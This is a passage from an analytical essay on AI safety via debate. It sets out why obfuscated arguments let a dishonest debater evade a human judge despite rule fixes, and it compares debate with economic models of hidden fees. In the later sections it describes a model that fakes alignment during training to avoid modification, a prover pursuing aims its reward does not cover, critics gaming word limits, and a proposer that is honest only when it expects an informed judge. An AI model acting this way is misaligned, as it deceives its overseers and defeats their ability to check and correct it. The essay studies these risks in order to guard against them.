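**Structured claims**, the short claims debaters made in each round of the physics debates, dealt with evasion because each had to answer a specific subquestion. The opponent could offer a different answer to the same subquestion, much as insurers with common terms must state their prices for the same cover.

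The team also stopped asking the judge whether a claim was true and instead asked which of two answers was better, because the truth of a claim can depend on its wording. For example, France has no king, so it is unclear whether "The King of France is bald" is false or meaningless.

**The meta-debate question** dealt with true claims that together give a false impression. In the puzzle about the ice cube with an air bubble, a debater could truthfully say that the bubble makes the cube float higher and that the air escapes when the ice melts. This suggests that the water level falls, but it stays the same because the air weighs almost nothing. The honest debater could not win by attacking either claim, so the team added a question to every round asking which answer was better given everything both sides had said in that round. The honest debater could choose this question and explain why the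 claims were misleading.

Cross-examination, which Barnes and colleagues had introduced in 2019, dealt with debaters who changed what they meant by their words. A debater might say that a ball on a string "speeds up", and later claim to have meant whichever kind of speed was more convenient. With AI debaters, the developers save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can question the copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate has moved on to, so it cannot adjust its answer to suit.

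People can't be copied, so the team tried two substitutes. It let debaters go back and change course if an answer surprised them, and it also brought in a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement.

**Recursion payments** addressed stalling. If a random draw decided who chose each topic, the dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, and the debate might never reach a claim simple enough for the judge. Under this rule, debaters had to give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. If neither was willing, the debate ended. If both were, a random draw decided who chose.

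**Proper scoring rules** dealt with exaggerated confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under a proper scoring rule, debaters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. One such rule scores each debater by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome. In 50 such claims, about 49 would be true, and the dishonest debater would score 0.02 points more than the honest one on each, or about 1 point in total. On the one false claim, it would score 5.3 points less.

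A related rule handled claims that depend on each other. Suppose the honest debater knows that claims A and B cannot both be true, but not which one is false. Giving each a 50% chance would suggest a 25% chance that both are true. The rule let the debater instead give A a 50% chance and say that B is certainly false if A is true.

### Why the obfuscated argument survived

A rule can describe each of these tricks, such as dodging a question or changing the meaning of a word. A debater can make an obfuscated argument without using any of them. The claims can be precise and consistent, and they would prove the conclusion if they were all true.

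The honest debater therefore has nothing to attack on the meta-debate question, because in the logic example A and A ⇒ F do imply F. Cross-examination was supposed to force the dishonest debater either to contradict itself or to commit to every detail and let the opponent find the flaw. With an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater can safely commit to every detail because the opponent doesn't know where the flaw is.

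Recursion payments could even discourage the honest debater. If a win is worth 1 point and each choice of topic deducts 0.01, a debater who followed the ten-round argument to the end would lose 0.10 points for a one in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim. A debater who wanted to maximise their score would stop choosing topics, leaving the judge with a claim too complicated to check.

Scoring rules reward accurate probabilities, but in an obfuscated argument the accurate probability for almost any step is close to 100%. The honest debater's advantage depends on the rare debate that reaches the false step, and the judge's errors can hide this advantage. Suppose the judge gets one simple claim in 100 wrong. The judge will then reject 1% of randomly checked claims if the argument is sound, and 1.1% if one of its 1,024 final claims is false. Telling these rates apart would take roughly 40,000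 checks.

The rule for dependent claims comes closest to helping. It lets the honest debater say, without specifying which, that exactly one of two claims must be false. Prover-estimator debate later built on a similar idea. But a debate under the 2020 rules still ended with the judge ruling on a single claim, and that claim was nearly always true.

### What length limits and fixed formats shut out

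A length limit can prevent obfuscated arguments if it covers the whole argument, because the critic can then read every step, as in doubly-efficient debate. The limit Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 covers only the statements made along one branch.

Suppose an answer rests on two claims, each of those rests on two more, and so on for six levels. The argument then has 126 claims below the answer, or 3,150 words at 25 words per claim. A debate that follows one branch covers only 12 of these claims, which fit into 300 words. If the 300-word limit applies to the whole argument, it excludes this answer even if it is true. If it applies only to the branch, it allows the true answer but also an obfuscated argument of the same shape, in which a critic who has to guess will find the flaw one time in 64.

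The honest physics arguments would have exceeded a strict limit, since two of them would have had more than 60 claims if written out in full. The format in Carro and colleagues' experiments, three turns of 100 words, has room for about 12 claims.

Fixed formats can also disadvantage an honest debater who chooses a poor structure at the start. In Barnes and Christiano's honest argument about icebergs, the debater's answer was correct, but the debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one claim, because it was hard to support with a quotation. To avoid this, the debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

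Other true answers rest on an expert's experience and cannot easily be broken into steps. One reader of the 2020 post argued that people with different worldviews rarely disagree about just one step, because each can justify a disputed step with other beliefs that the opponent also rejects. The reader's example was an argument about whether God is more complex than the life he is supposed to explain. A Christian can reply that God is perfectly simple, which makes sense within Christian beliefs but not within the opponent's. A format that moves to ever smaller claims depends on the judge eventually reaching one that can be settled separately.

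Ofgem allowed suppliers to apply for exemptions from its tariff rules, but one supplier waited more than 80 days for a decision. Littlechild objected that the regulator then had to keep judging which exceptions were good for customers. A debate judge who could extend a length limit for some arguments would have a similar problem, because the limit was meant to spare the judge from deciding which long arguments deserve the extra length.

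### Which precedents carry over

The table pairs each market rule with the debate rule it most resembles:

| Market rule | Similar debate rule | What improved | Where the difficulty went |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most four tariffs per supplier | Length limit | Very little in the surveys | White labels; some useful tariffs disappeared |
| One standing charge and one unit price | Structured claims | Very little in the surveys | Some light users paid more |
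| The same cost-sharing terms for all insurers | Both sides answer the same subquestions | Buyers chose more generous plans | Buyers were no more sensitive to price |
| Compulsory fees in the advertised price | Cross-examination, which fixes meanings early | Buyers should overspend less | Optional extras, if Gabaix and Laibson are right |
| Cheapest tariff shown on the bill | A critic who must name a faulty step | About 8.5% of customers said they changed tariff | White labels and less frequent bills |

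The most useful lesson for debate is that it matters who decides what to leave out. A proposer who has to shorten an argument will cut whatever is least likely to win, just as energy suppliers dropped the tariffs that earned them least. An employer who removes the worst plans from a menu has different incentives. A rule that lets the critic choose which claim to expand is closer to the employer's case, because a critic who knows which claim is weakest gains by keeping it in the debate.

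It also seems safe to expect new tricks in anything a rule doesn't cover. Reinforcement learning can find gaps by trial and error over thousands of debates, without the managers and lawyers that energy suppliers needed to find the gap for white labels. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment stayed within its word limit but still used capitals and bold text.

The energy cap's small effect on customers is weak evidence against length limits in debate. The cap applied to each supplier, so the total number of tariffs kept growing as new suppliers entered the market. A debate has only two sides, so limiting the length of each side's argument also limits how much the judge has to read.

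The Massachusetts result is only suggestive, because it comes from one state and concerns prices. But it may be that standardising arguments makes them easier for a judge to follow without making the judge better at telling which one is true. Researchers could test this by giving judges the same debates in free and fixed formats and measuring how often they are right. Asking judges how difficult the debates were would not be enough, since Ofgem's customers could report that comparing tariffs was slightly less difficult and still stay on expensive ones.

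## Where the market models do not fit debate

Comparing market rules with debate rules means treating a debater as a kind of seller and the judge as a kind of buyer. Most of the assumptions this brings in, about what sellers know, what else they could offer and what they gain from silence, hold only partly in debate.

### Who gains from revealing a flaw

A critic who reveals a flaw wins the debate, whereas an honest hotel in Gabaix and Laibson's model wins no guests by warning travellers about a rival's fees. Irving and colleagues proposed that one flaw in one of the opponent's arguments should be enough to win, however many arguments the opponent gave, which makes the critic's task easier still. In competitive debating, by contrast, debaters lose marks if they leave any argument unanswered.

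Even in markets, rivals do not always stay silent. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017), in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, work out when they do. In their model, buyers overlook a fee they cannot avoid, and sellers cannot cut the visible price below a floor. American law creates such a floor for mutual funds, for example, by forbidding discounts for new investors.

Suppose a product costs $100 to supply, the price floor is $80, the hidden fee is $40, and buyers who knew the full price would pay at most $108. Sellers who stay silent earn $20 per customer. A seller who reveals everyone's fees can charge $108 and take the whole market, earning $8 per customer. If two sellers stay silent, each earns $10 for every buyer in the market, so neither reveals the fees. If there are three, each earns $6.67 by staying silent, which is less than $8, so one of them reveals the fees.

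Now suppose informed buyers would pay at most $95, perhaps because a better product exists. No seller could profit from this product once buyers understood its price, so the fee stays hidden no matter how many sellers there are. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that bad products can remain profitable because better ones are available.

*Unshrouding for Competitive Advantage* (2013) changes the timing, letting sellers reveal fees before they set prices. For almost all parameter values, at least one seller then reveals fees to spoil its rival's plan.

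The economic reason to stay silent about a flaw mostly disappears in debate, because a critic does not have to sell the judge anything after revealing it. The reason remains when both debaters rely on the same bad premise. But rewarding critics for successful accusations also encourages false ones, which a judge may find harder to check than a hotel's price list. Elasky and colleagues suggest that before relying on debate, developers test whether the judge will verify what the critic says.

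### What the debaters know

In Grossman's model, a buyer can assume the worst about an unlabelled box because the seller knows what is in it. A proposer with an obfuscated argument may truthfully say that it doesn't know which step is false. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states that its opponent "can do no better than random guessing" and describes the problem as an active area of research. The judge therefore can't infer where the flaw is from either side's silence, so the disclosure argument fails. Arora and colleagues' model of hidden bad loans comes closest, but the bank in that model knows which loans are bad.

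Sometimes nobody knows that an argument is flawed. Barnes and Christiano mention incorrect proofs that people believed for years. A reply below their post explains how the same problem could affect iterated amplification. A model might split a hard question into sub-questions that it doesn't know how to answer, and its supervisors could not always tell the result from a good answer without unpacking everything. This can happen without an opponent or any motive to mislead. The market models start from a conflict of interest, so removing the conflict would solve the problem they describe, but it would not be enough here.

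Grossman's warranties carry over to debate better than his labels, because a dealer can promise to repair a car without knowing which part will fail. A developer could similarly penalise a proposer whenever its answer turns out to be wrong. But the developer would have to learn the truth in time to use it in training, and developers want debate mainly for questions where they won't.

### One reward, two kinds of concealment

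In the earlier hotel example, 80% of guests overlook the extras, and guests bear an average cost of $102, including any inconvenience. Suppose a regulator offers a $1,000 reward to any hotel that tells travellers about a rival's hidden fees. Reading the rival's price list takes an hour, so hotels quickly claim the money.

Once every guest knows about the extras, the hotels do best by switching to the $90 room with $10 extras, and the average cost falls to $100. Any payment that covers the hour's work would have the same effect, because the only thing missing was a reason to tell guests about the extras.

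Suppose a critic is offered the same kind of reward for refuting the ten-round argument in Barnes and Christiano's logic example. The critic is certain that the answer is wrong, but it will still find the one false claim among 1,024 only by luck. Doubling the reward does not change this.

Letting the critic check any final claim for one unit of effort helps little. The search would take about 512 checks on average, so a reward worth more than 512 units would justify it. But the proposer can then split its claims for another ten rounds. This adds ten steps to the branch that the debaters explore and raises the average search to about 524,000 checks, so the reward would have to grow a thousandfold to justify the search.

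*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw.

Changing what the critic is rewarded for can help. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator only has to give each of the 1,024 claims a one in 1,024 chance of being false. This doesn't expose the flaw, but the prover no longer gains by giving the false answer.

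### When no plain version exists

Gabaix and Laibson assume that a seller could reveal its hidden fees at almost no cost. Ellison and Wolitzky likewise attribute many delays to a seller's failure to take a simple step that would help buyers, such as posting a full list of fees. In these models, a plain version of the offer is available, so requiring it would do buyers little harm.

Kovařík and Carey describe questions where only one side needs a complex argument. Suppose the debate is about whether 20 switches are all on. Each switch is equally likely to be on or off, and each debater can reveal 15 of them. If all 20 are on and the honest debater reveals 15, the judge's estimate that all are on rises from about one in a million to only 3%. The dishonest debater only has to talk about something else. A judge would be wrong to blame the honest side for not making a simpler case, because there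 isn't one.

A debate can sometimes work without a short argument if the critic knows where to look. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an AI system proposes a large change to a program, and a second system, acting as reviewer, claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that uses a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the program uses a different version of the library. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the change. The economic advice to distrust avoidable complexity therefore applies to debate only when a short argument exists or a critic could find the disputed point.

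The market models also limit obfuscation in a way that debate does not. In the earlier example of the two shops, a visit could not last longer than about 84 minutes, because shoppers who expected a longer one would stay at home. Shoppers experience the whole delay, but a judge sees only one branch of an argument. With two claims of 25 words in each round, a 30-round debate takes 1,500 words, which a judge can read in a few minutes, even though the full argument would have more than a billion final claims.

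The judge's patience therefore does little to limit the size of the argument. But under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' stability condition, small errors in the subclaims cannot overturn the answer, so nobody needs to search the whole argument to find out whether the answer is right.

### One judge and one answer

Informed buyers protect uninformed ones because a shop charges everybody the same price. A debate has only one judge, so there is no better-informed judge to keep the proposer honest. Developers could recreate some of this protection by sending a random share of debates to a judge who knows the answer.

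Suppose ordinary judges accept a persuasive false answer 70% of the time and a true one 60% of the time, while an informed judge is always right. A proposer then wins more often by telling the truth if the informed judge decides more than one debate in 11. This incentive holds only if the proposer cannot tell which debates those are. Heidhues and colleagues find a similar weakness in markets. If informed buyers can choose a better product, they leave the bad one to uninformed buyers and put no pressure on its sellers. Likewise, a proposer that could tell which debates the informed judge would decide could answer honestly in those and mislead the ordinary judges in the rest.

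The models also assume that a seller can overcharge by a little, which is how prices climb in Diamond's market and in Ellison and Wolitzky's. A proposer who must answer yes or no cannot distort its answer by a little, so such a debate has no equivalent of the gradual climb to the monopoly price. The models fit better when a claim can vary by degree, such as a forecast or a statement of confidence.

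An average price describes the harm to buyers fairly well, but average accuracy is a poorer measure of the harm from a judge's errors. A buyer who pays $55 instead of $45 has lost $10, while a judge who is right 95% of the time may still be wrong about something as serious as whether a bridge is safe.

The best guarantee for prover-estimator debate is also an average. Under strict conditions, a corollary of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a prover trained to equilibrium will answer more than 95% of questions correctly. When ρ is 4 and the debate has four rounds, these conditions mean that the honest prover's argument can be unstable on at most one question in 25,600, and that the prover can lack the answers to its subclaims on at most one in 25,600.

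### What the trainer can change

A regulator can fine a shop for hiding fees, but the shop will still want the highest profit it can get. The UK AI Security Institute points out that AI differs from most economic models because training can change what the sender of a message wants. A trainer can make debate a zero-sum game, so that the critic has a motive to expose its rival, which the hotel in Gabaix and Laibson's model lacked.

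However, the trainer cannot fully control a debater's aims by setting the rewards. The institute asks how debate would change if a model knew that it was being trained and wanted to avoid being modified. Such a model might behave as the rewards require only during training.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes a more ordinary gap, in which a prover answers correctly but also pursues an aim that its reward does not cover. For example, a prover that has to show a bridge is unsafe might have several sufficient sets of evidence. It could choose the set that subtly suggests neglected maintenance as the cause, although nobody asked about the cause, and still earn its full reward.

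Economic results about designing rewards also have gaps. The institute cites a 2015 result by Carroll that an employer who doesn't know everything a worker could do should pay the worker a fixed share of the output. The proof assumes that the worker cannot severely harm the employer, for example through sabotage. The institute does not want to make that assumption about an AI system.

The right rewards also do not remove the need for other rules. Kenton and colleagues set their critic's rewards themselves but still needed a word limit, and they would like to find a less restrictive method.

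### What the models still explain

The strongest argument for using the market models is that they explain how obfuscation can arise without coordination. Each seller in Ellison and Wolitzky's model gains from the delay it imposes on shoppers. Each debater in training also receives its own reward, so it can learn to obfuscate without an agreement with its opponent.

Sellers can profit from delaying shoppers even if shoppers tire only very slightly, so developers should not dismiss a judge's small tendency to tire just because it changes few verdicts in a test.

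Added complexity can also offset easier checking. In the earlier example of a judge who checks an argument step by step, 67 steps were enough to make the judge give up. If a new tool halved the effort per step, a proposer could make the judge give up again by using 134 steps, leaving the judge no better or worse off than before. This fits Ellison and Wolitzky's finding that easier search can improve but not worsen the range of possible outcomes for shoppers, even though sellers add delay. A developer who measures the tool's benefit before the debaters adapt will probably overestimate it.

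The models also fit many of the failures researchers have seen so far, such as the capital letters and exaggerated claims that the critics in Kenton and colleagues' work used.

### How the models could mislead

Most remedies in the market models give somebody a better reason to reveal a problem or make it easier to notice. An obfuscated argument can survive these remedies, because the critic already wants to find the flaw and the judge is already paying attention. Developers could still see better results if they reward critics for exposing flaws, warn judges about long arguments and require a standard format while debaters rely on simple tricks. They might then wrongly conclude that they had solved obfuscation in general.

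The error would do the most harm with more capable debaters, who can write longer arguments about questions that developers cannot check. The market models could also make honest debaters look dishonest. In most of these models, the seller chooses the complexity, and a developer who applied that assumption to debate would penalise true answers that have no short argument.

How much this matters depends on how often trained debaters will find obfuscated arguments, which nobody has measured. If such arguments are rare in ordinary language, the market models will be a better guide to debate than their assumptions suggest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think obfuscation is likely to result from recursive debate in some settings, citing the human debates of 2020. Those debates show that skilled people can build such arguments when told to defend a wrong answer, but they are weaker evidence about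 what training would produce.

The table lists the market assumptions and how far the economic conclusions hold in debate:

| Assumption in the market models | What happens in debate | Does the economic conclusion survive? |
|---|---|---|
| A rival often gains nothing by revealing a hidden fee | The critic wins by revealing a flaw | No, except for flaws that both debaters share |
| The seller knows its own price and fees | Neither debater may know where the flaw is | Not for disclosure; warranties can work if the truth comes out in time |
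| The seller could offer a plain contract | A true answer may have no short argument | Only if a short argument exists or the critic can find the disputed point |
| Buyers' patience limits the delay | The judge sees one branch of an argument that can double in size every round | No, though stability provides another limit |
| Informed buyers protect the others | One judge decides each debate | Partly, if informed judges decide some debates and the proposer cannot tell which |
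| A price can be slightly too high | Many answers are simply right or wrong | Only for claims that come in degrees |
| A regulator cannot change what sellers want | The trainer sets the debaters' rewards | Partly, because the rewards may not control every aim |
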